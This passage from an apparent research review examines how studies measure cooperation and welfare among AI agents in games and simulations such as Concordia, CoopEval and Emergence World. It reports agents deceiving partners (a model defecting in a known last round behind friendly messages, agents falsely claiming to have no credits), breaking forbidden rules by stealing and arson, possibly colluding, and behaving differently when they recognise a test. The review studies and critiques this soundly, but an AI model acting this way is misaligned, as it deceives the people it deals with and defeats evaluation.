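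- In *visitor* mode, the tested agents are a minority and may have to adapt to the conventions of the others.
- In *resident* mode, they are the majority, and the test is whether their way of working survives a few strangers.
- In *universalisation* mode, every player is a copy of one agent, which answers the question "what if everyone behaved like that?"

Leibo and colleagues compared three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a prosocial version that shared rewards among all players during training. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower. In two coordination games, the prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well in self-play as the selfish versions but much worse with unfamiliar agents, because they had trained only with cooperators and defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better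 than chance.

Melting Pot's main score is the average payoff of the tested agents, and excludes the background population they interact with. When Leibo and colleagues scored that population separately, its members earned more on average with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. This matches the Prisoner's Dilemma result, but in a richer setting. A reader who saw only the main score would conclude that prosocial training had failed, although some of the benefit had gone to the background population.

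The comparison has two weaknesses. Sharing rewards changed the agents' incentives, but it also made learning harder, because an agent rewarded for other players' work has trouble learning which of its own actions helped. In the chemistry and cooking games, the prosocial agents learned badly and were also poor partners. Leibo and colleagues also trained each version only once per substrate, so their results don't show how much the outcome would vary between training runs.

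### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, brought the same approach to LLM agents. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report the results. The agents talk and act in plain language, and a "game master" program decides what happens as a result. There were five kinds of situation:

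| Situation | What the agents do | Where their interests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | Defecting can pay |
| Pub Coordination | Choose a pub to visit with friends, though some pubs close unexpectedly | Friends prefer different pubs |
| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | Each merchant wants a better price, but both lose if there is no deal |
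| Labor Collective Action | Decide whether to strike for higher wages | A worker who stays at work still gets paid |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance of two villages against raiders | Each side has to contribute and satisfy its own villagers |

Contestants wrote only the code that controls what the agent remembers and what it sends to the language model. Every entry used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and had the same limit on calls to it, so nobody could win by paying for a better model. Gemma 2 9B was small even by 2024 standards, so the scores are weak evidence of what today's agents can do.

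The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones, with new times, places and partners. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the theoretical minimum and 1 is the theoretical maximum. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' simple baseline, the "rational agent".

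The organisers labelled each scenario with the skills it seemed to require before the contest began, so nobody could fit the labels to the results. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring agents to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour.

The final round was a cross-play tournament between the top five agents and the baseline. Some agents' ranks depended on the ranking method, which readers can't see when a contest publishes only one ranking. MegaMind, which led the first phase, came last in the final by Elo rating, below the baseline, but fourth by three other methods. The same agent came first in the final by every method. It looked for common ground with others "while not forgetting personal expected profit", as its developer put it. In the first phase, it had ranked anywhere from 2nd to 13th depending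 on the method.

The contest compares whole agents, so it can't show whether looking for common ground is why the winning entry won. The entries also differed in many other ways, including memory, planning and how they modelled other agents. One losing entry had a detector for copies of itself, so that it could cooperate with them. This could help in resident mode, where most players are copies of the tested agent, but would be useless when none of the other players are copies.

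Smith and colleagues also define the score in two ways. Their protocol defines it as the share of the group that plays cooperative strategies, while their appendix bases it on the agent's own returns. They designed the scenarios so that an agent does well for itself only by finding gains for both sides. If the scenarios work as intended, the two definitions should roughly agree. Neither measures the whole group's welfare.

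### Scoring what agents think and say

An agent can score well for reasons that will not last. M3-Bench is meant to detect this by separately scoring what an agent does, the reasons it gives for each decision, and the messages it sends. Xie and colleagues tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 games, from one-round dilemmas to games with hidden roles.

In one example, the model Kimi-K2-Thinking plays ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-5.1, and both know when the game will end. Kimi cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. With the payoffs used, and assuming that GPT-5.1 cooperated throughout, the pair would earn 39 of a possible 40 points, so a welfare score would show almost no problem. But self-interest in Kimi's stated reasoning, scored from 0 to 100, had risen from 34 in the first three rounds to 63 in rounds four to nine and 94 in the last. Its messages stayed friendly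 while its promises became vaguer. Someone who had read the reasoning could have expected the defection and removed the temptation by hiding which round was last.

Xie and colleagues also found that models built for long reasoning often communicated poorly. In the hardest games, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 94 for reasoning and only 58 for communication.

These scores call for some caution, partly because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. They also used Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models under test, to grade the reasoning and the messages, though they found no significant sign of favouritism and human experts largely agreed with the grades. Their claim that people are more consistent than models across the three scores is less well supported. In the hardest games, people's average scores ranged from 77.5 to 84.7, a wider spread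 than GPT-5.1's 83.7 to 86.2.

Process measures can also mislead when used alone. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had groups of agents build a computer game together. Two older models kept proposing conflicting changes to the shared code, and few were accepted. Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, got most of their changes accepted by hardly touching each other's files, so their acceptance rate alone would overstate how well they worked together. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got its changes accepted. All the finished games were bad, including Sonnet 5's.

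### When several things change at once

In the same study, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 and used 6.5 million. Coordination therefore appears to reduce the tokens used per flaw by about two thirds, from roughly 310,000 to 100,000.

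However, the two methods differed in more than the forum. Anthropic had assigned the independent agents to each project's core code, while the group could search anywhere, and about half of the group's finds were outside the core. Anthropic judges that the two methods used about the same number of tokens per find within the core. A rough calculation from the totals gives about 200,000 tokens per core find for the group. The remaining gap between the methods may be partly luck, since the independent agents' figure rests on only 21 finds. The calculation could also understate the group's efficiency, because it includes tokens the group spent outside the core.

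The budgets also differed by a factor of four. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary because the group and the independent agents found only 12 of the same flaws, but that is more than half of what the independent agents found. The independent agents found just nine flaws that the group had missed.

A fair version of this test would give both sides the same model, number of agents, search area and tokens, switch the forum on for one side only, and repeat the comparison several times. As it stands, the experiment mostly shows that agents find more when they are allowed to search in more places, though Anthropic may well be right to predict that specialisation and coordination will win in the future. The experiment also counts flaws as a proxy for users' gains, which depend on how serious the flaws are and whether anybody fixes them.

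### The population can change the result

When a test uses copies of one model, their choices may not be independent. In Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their total reward. If people or different models had been playing, some would probably have defected earlier and others later or never. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of a project the same name. A test with copies can exaggerate both success and failure, because most of the agents do the same thing.

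Mixed populations bring different problems. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns run by the company Emergence AI. Each town had ten agents, which had to earn energy to survive. They could talk, trade and vote. They could also steal, punch each other and set fire to buildings, though the rules forbade these acts. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of models. The roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in all five, and each simulation lasted up to 15 days.

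| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 or 237 | 3 |

The crime counts come from Emergence AI's web page, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. It gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but a table in the paper adds up to 237.

Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but committed crimes in the mixed town, and this was the finding that attracted attention. Emergence AI presents it as evidence that a safe agent can learn bad habits from its neighbours. Donmez (2026) reported for the news agency Anadolu that the Claude agents "began engaging in theft, coercion, and other misconduct", but did not mention how many runs the result was based on.

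Akkil and colleagues compare designs using one published run per town. They ran each configuration "several times", without giving the number, and chose a run they consider representative. They say the overall pattern was the same in the other runs, and they make no statistical claims about the models.

The effect is also tiny. The mixed town had two Claude agents, which together committed 3 of the 237 crimes in 8,168 actions, and one agent committed all three. Grok agents changed much more, in the opposite direction, breaking the rules in 4.6% of their actions among themselves but only 0.4% in the mixed town. Copies of the same model also behaved very differently there. Two Gemini agents committed 216 crimes between them, and a third committed 3. With so much variation within one model, two Claude agents in one town can't establish how Claude agents behave alongside other models.

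The choice of measure also affects which design looks best. The all-Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions, with 18, mainly by agents who begged for credits and falsely claimed to have none. In the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 12 deceptions, none of them by Claude agents. The published runs could therefore equally support the claim that living in a mixed town made Claude agents more honest. The mixed town also ranked first for exploration, tool use, public writing and trade, though seven of its ten agents died. A researcher who chose among the paper's eleven indicators after seeing the results could make that town look like the most successful of the five.

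### Do games predict anything outside games?

Some researchers in cooperative AI doubt that more Prisoner's Dilemma experiments will reveal much about agents in real use. One reason is that models' choices can depend on how a game is worded, as GT-HarmBench showed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in its review of economic games. The classic games also appear throughout models' training data, so a model may be repeating a textbook answer. And a model that is bad at pursuing goals may cooperate only because it fails to work out that defecting would score higher, whereas a more capable successor might work this out and defect.

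The most troubling reason is that models may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. A table of payoffs can give the test away, since few real tasks come with one. Some experiments, including those in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, replace "cooperate" and "defect" with meaningless labels, but a model can still recognise the payoffs. If recognising the test makes every design behave a little better, all the scores will be too high, though the ranking may still be right. But if a selfish design behaves well only when it recognises a test, the experiment won't detect how it differs from a cooperative one.

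The critics propose measuring the individual abilities and dispositions that affect whether an agent cooperates. These include whether it keeps a promise even when that leaves it worse off, can tell who is trustworthy, follows a group's norms, wants to do better than others for its own sake, or is easy to exploit. Researchers would measure how much of each property an agent has and, separately, how each property affects the outcome when agents interact. They could test promise-keeping, for example, in a delivery task, a negotiation and a coding project, none of which has to look like a game. The results would then depend less on one story or payoff table, and the test would be harder to recognise.

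Concordia offers some early evidence for this approach. Smith and colleagues used the skills that each scenario required to predict agents' scores on data they had held back. These predictions were more accurate overall than guessing each agent's average, but less accurate for some agents. But they inferred the agents' skills from the contest itself, so it remains open whether separate tests of the same skills would predict scores as well. An agent could also pass every test and still do harm if the list of tested properties leaves out something important, which is why the critics would keep simulations as a check on their predictions.

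Researchers who use games reply that realism makes failures hard to explain. Xie and colleagues argue that open-ended simulations mix many causes together, while a classic game isolates one conflict and comes with decades of data on how people play it. In Emergence World, for example, crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, but it is unclear why. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves, but Emergence AI reports that crime levelled off once seven of the ten agents had died.

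Games also specify everyone's payoffs, so an experimenter can calculate the highest possible welfare and how far the agents fell short of it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) points out that games separate individual incentives from collective welfare and help to distinguish failures such as defecting, free-riding and failing to coordinate. These failures need different remedies.

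This is a good reason to use games to find out why a design fails, but it doesn't show that the results carry over to real use. Concordia gives some reason to doubt that they do. Several contestants reported that their agents did much worse in the final tests than during development, even though both used the same five kinds of situation. If results can change that much between simulated situations of the same kind, a ranking from a game is at best a hypothesis about real users. Randomised trials with people would be a much stronger test of it.

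## How much welfare do self-interested agents reach, with and without rules that reward cooperation?

Tewolde and colleagues tested how much a platform's rules matter when its agents are selfish. They told six language models to maximise their own points and varied only the rules. They presented the benchmark, CoopEval, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning (working through a long chain of thought before answering), and Gemini 3 Flash without it. They played four social dilemmas in every combination of partners, including copies of themselves, and made more than 50,000 decisions.

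### Four dilemmas without extra rules

One of the games is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used throughout this report. The others are:

- *Public Goods.* Three players each decide whether to put 1 point into a common pot. The pot grows by half and all three share it equally, so each point put in returns 0.5 to everyone. A contributor loses 0.5 overall, while the other two gain 0.5 each. A player who takes a share without contributing is free-riding.
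- *Traveler's Dilemma.* Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that number. If not, both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Naming 5 together brings 5 each, but a player who switches to 4 gets 6. By the same logic 3 beats 4 and 2 beats 3, so two calculating players end up with 2 each.
- *Trust Game.* An investor decides whether to hand over 4 more points, which a partner will multiply, and the partner decides whether to share the proceeds. If the investor pays and the partner shares, both get 10. If the investor pays and the partner keeps everything, they get 0 and 20. If neither cooperates, they get 4 each.

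The recent models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cooperated about half the time, and it still free-rode in about 80% of Public Goods games. Tewolde and colleagues hid the games' names and called the actions A0 and A1, but in a transcript they published, Gemini identified the game as "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma".

Payoffs were rescaled so that results could be combined across games, with 0 for the result when everyone defects and 1 for the result when everyone cooperates. Without extra rules, the models averaged 0.07. GPT-4o scored −0.13, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected, because the others exploited it.

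### How each mechanism makes cooperation pay

Under *repetition*, the same players meet again and remember what happened. After each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, there is an 80% chance of another. If your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects forever, defecting gains you 1 point now and loses you 1 point in every later round. There are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 later rounds on average, so you lose more than you gain. This is true whenever the chance of another round is above one half.

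The threat can't deter defection in a round that the players know is the last, and Kimi-K2-Thinking defected against GPT-5.1 in such a round. In the ten-round games of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten.

Under *reputation*, players change partners every round but can see their new partner's record. CoopEval has two versions of this rule. Reputation− shows what the partner did in recent rounds. Reputation+ also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done before that, and so on. The extra history can show why a player defected. If Ann defects against Bob because he cheated somebody else, her next partner sees her defection but needs Bob's record to know that she was punishing him for cheating.

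Under *mediation*, players can let a third party with a public plan choose for them. A good plan for the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. If the other player delegates, delegating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. If the other player acts alone, delegating yields the same as defecting, because the mediator then defects. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better. A mediator that always cooperated would be useless, because delegating to it would be the same as cooperating without a mediator.

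Under *contracts*, players agree on payments that depend on what they do. The contract from the first section, under which a defector pays the other player 2, turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into this game:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The contract only moves points between players. Any payment above 1 would work, because a player gains only 1 by defecting in the original game.

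The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one and voted for as many proposals as it liked, and a random draw settled ties. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four families. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, each mechanism has an equilibrium that gives the players the payoffs of the better outcome. For repetition and reputation, this holds only if another round is likely enough. The equilibrium is also subgame perfect, meaning that if a player deviates, the others still want to carry out the punishment.

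The theorem covers only one of the two reputation systems, Reputation+. For Reputation−, the paper proves a weaker result, an ordinary Nash equilibrium that may depend on threats players would not carry out. The theorem also assumes that players can see the whole history, but in the experiments they saw only the last three rounds. Repetition and both reputation systems, as tested, therefore have only the weaker guarantee.

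The bad equilibria also remain. If everyone else defects no matter what and refuses every contract, a player can do no better than to do the same. Cooperation is therefore possible among selfish agents, but the theorem doesn't establish whether real models will find it.

### What the models achieved

These are the average scores, with the paper's results for each game converted to the same scale:

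| Rules | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | **0.07** |
| Reputation+ | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | **0.23** |
| Reputation− | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | **0.32** |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | **0.59** |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | **0.70** |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | **0.80** |

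Much of the contracts' lead comes from Public Goods. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they barely beat repetition, and in the Trust Game repetition did best. One likely reason for their advantage in Public Goods is that a contract can penalize only the free-rider, while a player in a group of three can punish a free-rider only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurts the other contributor.

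In the Trust Game, once the investor invests, the two players get 20 points between them whether the partner shares the proceeds or keeps them all. The Trust Game column averages over both players, so it measures only how often the investor invests. An investor who always invested and was cheated every time would still produce a score of 1.

The models designed the rules fairly easily. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70–90% of the time, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. The weaker models had more trouble using the rules. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which helps to explain why mediation came second.

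Reputation worked surprisingly badly. In Public Goods and the Traveler's Dilemma, every model except Gemini free-rode or undercut in 50–100% of its first rounds, before anyone had a record. When a partner had defected in the previous round, models defected 80–100% of the time, so early defections spread quickly. Models even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

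More information led to worse results. Reputation+ scored below Reputation−, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma both did better when the record covered two rounds than when it covered three or four. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which GPT-OSS-20B, with reasoning switched off, cooperated in 99% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when it could see one past round and in 25% when it could see 80. But the Gemma and Llama models in the same test almost always cooperated, however many past rounds they could see.

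Tewolde suspects that reputation did poorly partly because the agents had no agreed way to read the records, such as a shared norm about when defecting is justified. A norm could be built into the system, but *Talk Judge Cooperate Gossip Driven Indirect Reciprocity in Self Interested LLM Agents* argues that classic reputation systems have fixed norms tied to one game and need a central monitor, which an open network of agents may not have.

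### Who gets the gains

Contracts had the highest average, but the six models did not share the gains equally. The models' individual averages ran from 0.50 to 0.65 under repetition, from 0.24 to 0.87 under mediation, and from 0.45 to 1.14 under contracts. A platform owner who cared only about the worst-off model's user would rank repetition first, though its lead over contracts is well within the margin of error, and mediation a distant third. Contracts still rank first by geometric mean.

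A model can score above 1 because contracts move points between players. In Public Goods with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 that each player gets when all three contribute. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. The margin of error on Claude's figure is very wide, but Tewolde and colleagues also say that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

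Large payments add to the risk. An example contract in the paper awards 18 points for cooperating and charges 3 for defecting, so in a two-player game a lone defector would lose 21 points to the cooperator. That is a strong incentive to cooperate, but also a heavy loss for the user of an agent that makes one mistake.

### What happens when successful models spread

Tewolde and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory, to simulate users switching to agents that earn more. Each model starts with an equal share of the population. At every step, the simulation calculates each model's average payoff against the current mix, multiplies its share by *e* to the power of 0.1 times that payoff, and rescales the shares to add up to 1. After 1,000 steps, models that earn less than the rest have mostly disappeared.

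Whether the cooperators' share grows or shrinks depends on the rules. In a Prisoner's Dilemma without a contract, defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators, so one step reduces the cooperators' share from 50% to about 47.5%. If everyone has signed the contract above, cooperators earn 1 more than defectors, and the same step raises the cooperators' share from 50% to about 52.5%.

The real models followed this pattern. Without a mechanism, competition for users among the six models lowered average welfare from 0.07 to 0.02, as GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, died out. With the same models, competition raised welfare from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition, from 0.70 to 1.00 under mediation and from 0.80 to 1.00 under contracts. The method can't be applied to the reputation systems because it needs a fixed table of payoffs for each pairing, and partners keep changing under those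 systems.

This is the most encouraging result in CoopEval, but the score of 1.00 is less impressive than it sounds. The simulation only reweights payoffs that CoopEval had already measured, so no model learns anything and no new model enters with a cleverer way to cheat. Welfare rises because models that handle the rules badly drop out, which removes their users from the average. Someone who kept using GPT-4o under mediation would score 0.25 even though the reported welfare is 1.00. Selection also can't move a population out of a bad equilibrium if it starts in one, because nobody gains by proposing a contract that the others always refuse.

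### How far the results reach

CoopEval's games have only two or three players and at most four actions, and all but the Trust Game are symmetric. Each combination of models, game and rules ran only three times, so the averages are much more reliable than the result of any single match-up. The newest models tested date from 2025. Tewolde calls the ranking of mechanisms a starting point, because the benchmark tests only one or two versions of each and others could change the order.

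*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a richer game, in which two players cross a board of red and blue squares. Players must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square, and one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Reaching the far corner is worth 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over. Players can promise to supply the chips for each other's later moves, but nothing enforces these promises. Six models, each playing a copy of itself, failed to keep 32% of them on average.

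When the players could first negotiate a contract that a program enforced, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. This scale differs from CoopEval's, partly because on some boards both players can finish without any help. Contracts written in ordinary language did much worse. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with an enforced program, 61% with no contract and 46% with an ordinary-language contract, which seemed to make agents complacent about the further trades they still needed. (The next section returns to what contracts leave out.)

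On boards where one player could finish alone but the other needed help, the weaker player's score was 68% higher with the programmed contract, while the stronger player's did not change significantly. This outcome is good by Rawlsian standards but odd for supposedly selfish agents, since the stronger player had no significant gain from helping. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to spot better deals and settled for balanced ones. If so, better negotiators could reverse the result. When contracts transferred points instead of chips, stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

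Both studies assume that enforcement is free and never fails. This favours contracts and mediators over repetition, which needs no enforcer. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, players averaged 1.84 points with contracts and 1.77 with repetition, so deducting 0.08 points per player for enforcement would put contracts below repetition. In Public Goods, contracts would stay ahead even after a much larger deduction.

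The games also contain no bystanders. Tewolde and colleagues warn that mechanisms that help agents cooperate could also help them collude, and a benchmark without bystanders would count collusion as a success.

### Does reasoning make agents selfish?

Two studies from 2025 blamed selfish behaviour on reasoning. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models from four developers play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, 100 times each. These are the numbers of games in which they cooperated:

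| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 95 | 16 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 100 | 96 |

The models in the same row may differ in more than reasoning, but Li and Shirado also varied how much a single model reasoned. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of Public Goods games when it answered directly, and in 33% when it had to work through 15 steps first. In repeated games, groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points after ten rounds, while groups of four o1 agents averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but each additional o1 lowered the group's earnings.

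Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found something similar in a 15-round Public Goods game where seven agents could choose to join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. Agents running on o1-mini free-rode 69% of the time, while the four non-reasoning models never did. However, o3-mini, which is also a reasoning model, never free-rode at its medium setting.

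Their payoffs also show again how far cooperation and welfare can come apart. At its high setting, o3-mini contributed more than twice as much as o1-mini but earned less, 37 tokens per round against 40. Universal free-riding would also have brought 40. The difference came from punishment, which cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3, whereas a reward only moved a token from one agent to another. (The figure for o3-mini comes from a single run.)

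Tewolde and colleagues dispute that reasoning causes defection, because in CoopEval Gemini 3 Flash defected with reasoning switched off, and Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model, also defected. They speculate that the tendency to defect has spread because developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models.

Their evidence does show that a model can defect without reasoning, as DeepSeek-V3 had already done in 2025. But the experiments differed in whether they gave the models a goal. CoopEval told its agents to maximise their own points, which in a single Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting. The 2025 studies deliberately set no goal, so the models had to choose their own. Li and Shirado's payoffs are CoopEval's multiplied by 100, yet GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time in their version and only about half the time in CoopEval's. The instruction to maximise points may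 account for much of that gap, although CoopEval also asked GPT-4o to think step by step. In one of Li and Shirado's step-by-step runs, GPT-4o ended its list of steps with a reminder to "ensure self-interest", although it had not been given that goal.

Closer comparisons suggest that the developer and the prompt affect cooperation more than reasoning does. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39–40% of the time both with and without its thinking mode, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with it and 28.5% without. A model's developer predicted cooperation better than its reasoning ability, size or generation did. The comparison is imperfect because the models without a thinking mode also wrote out some reasoning before they chose. In the same study, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the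 time, although it had cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 games.

Reasoning may make agents respond more strongly to incentives. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that reasoning models gave more weight to their partner's strategy than other models did. Unlike the other models, they cooperated every time when the game made cooperation the best choice for each player. According to *SODE* (2026), reasoning models often defected because they calculated the payoffs for only a single turn, and a prompt to consider the long run made one of them adapt more closely to its partner's strategy. If reasoning does make agents more responsive to incentives, stronger reasoning will lower welfare in a social dilemma without rules that reward cooperation, but raise it when such rules are added.

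Of the models tested in CoopEval, GPT-4o cooperated the most when no mechanism rewarded cooperation, but scored the lowest under repetition, mediation and contracts. In some games it correctly worked out which action was best, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Some of its apparent generosity without a mechanism may therefore have been random choice.

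## Do agents built to care about others produce more welfare?

Rules can make selfish agents cooperate, but a developer can also change what the agents want. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, define a prosocial agent as one that maximises

own payoff + λ × total payoff,

where the total includes the agent's own payoff, and λ (lambda) is 0 for a selfish agent.

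Suppose an agent values its own payoff plus λ times the two players' total payoff. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, let mutual cooperation give each player 2 and mutual defection give each player 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Against a cooperator, the agent values cooperating at 2 + 4λ and defecting at 3 + 3λ. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 0 + 3λ and defecting at 1 + 2λ. The difference is λ − 1 in both cases, so the agent is indifferent when λ is 1 and strictly prefers to cooperate when λ is above 1.

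This matches the threshold of ½ in the first section, because an agent with this objective values the other player's payoff at λ / (1 + λ) of its own. That fraction never exceeds 1, so even the most prosocial agent of this kind values a stranger's point at most as much as its own user's.

### Guilt and envy in learning agents

Before LLM agents existed, researchers gave social preferences to agents that learn small video games by trial and error. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from behavioural economics for people who dislike unequal outcomes. With two players, the objective is

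own payoff − α × (how far the agent is behind) − β × (how far it is ahead).

The α term crudely models envy, and the β term crudely models guilt. In larger groups, the agent averages these gaps over all the other players.

Such an agent cooperates more selectively than one with a high λ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator brings it 3 − 3β, so it returns cooperation if β is above ⅓. Against a defector, cooperating brings 0 − 3α and defecting brings 1, so it defects. An agent with λ above 1 cooperates in both cases.

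Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in Clean Up and in Harvest, a game where apples run out if agents eat them too fast. Agents could fine each other, and each fine took 1 point from the agent imposing it and 50 from its target. With guilt, two of the five agents in Clean Up did most of the cleaning, and the group collected many more apples. Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest. Envy didn't help in Clean Up, but in Harvest a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining greedy agents. Those fines took a very large share of the group's rewards.

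Guilt seems to help partly because it penalises a selfish act immediately, long before the apples run out. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Clean Up, the benefit disappeared. They also called their guilty agents "quite exploitable", since guilt worked only if most of the group had it.

Wei and colleagues combined concern for others with concern for fairness in one formula, (*a*·*x*ᵏ + (1 − *a*)·*y*ᵏ)^(1/*k*), where *x* is an agent's own reward, *y* is another agent's reward, and *a* is how selfish the agent is. At *k* = 1 this is a weighted sum, and as *k* becomes very negative it approaches the lower of the two rewards. The agents apply the formula to the rewards they expect in future, whereas Hughes and colleagues' agents used only past rewards. Concern for others led agents to clean the river, and concern for fairness led both agents to clean it.

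All these agents need to know how well the others are doing. In a simulation they can read each other's rewards, but real agents rarely can. Mohamed and colleagues therefore trained agents to estimate them. Each agent learns which events bring it a reward, such as eating an apple, and assumes that the same events are worth as much to others. These are the averages over eight training runs in Clean Up, with five agents:

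| Agents | Apples collected | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolent, see others' rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimate others' rewards | 1,286 | 83 |
| Averse to inequality, see others' rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Averse to inequality, estimate others' rewards | 1,353 | 251 |

The benevolent agents value the others' average reward and don't object to inequality. Oddly, the inequality-averse agents did better with less information. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that current rewards make cleaners look worse off than they are, because cleaning earns no reward until the new apples appear. The version that estimated rewards also counted expected future rewards, which corrects for this. The designs differ in other ways too, so estimating may not itself be an advantage.

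In a Harvest-like game with seven agents, benevolent agents that saw each other's rewards earned more in total than selfish agents (657 points against 211), but their poorest member earned less (under 1 point against 28). Inequality-averse agents with the same information averaged −1,935 points, which is possible only if they fined each other heavily. A control group had the highest Nash welfare. Its agents ignored each other, and Mohamed and colleagues had only rescaled each agent's own rewards.

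### What contracts cannot see

Huang and colleagues argue that prosocial agents are needed even if contracts can make selfish agents cooperate, because real contracts are incomplete. An incomplete contract treats situations that call for different actions as if they were the same, or fails to cover something that nobody can verify.

Suppose a lake holds 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's harvest multiply by 1.5 in a bad month and by 2.5 in a good one. The fishers can take 33 tons in a bad month and 60 in a good one without shrinking the stock. If the contract cannot distinguish the months, it must set one quota for both, which will be too high for bad months, too low for good ones, or both.

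Hidden effort causes a similar problem. In the paper's main example, two firms send AI agents to build software together. A contract can stop an agent from contributing nothing, but neither firm can see whether the other's agent is working hard. Huang and colleagues turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into such a game by splitting each action into a high-effort and a low-effort version. Applying their formula to the payoffs above, and multiplying by 12 to avoid fractions, gives this game once a contract has forced both players to cooperate:

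| | Player 2 works hard | Player 2 slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 works hard** | 22, 22 | 19, 24 |
| **Player 1 slacks** | 24, 19 | 18, 18 |

The total is highest, at 44, when both players work hard, but a selfish player whose partner works hard gains 2 by slacking. A fine would not help, because no one can prove who slacked. In the best equilibrium, one player works hard and the other slacks, for a total of 43.

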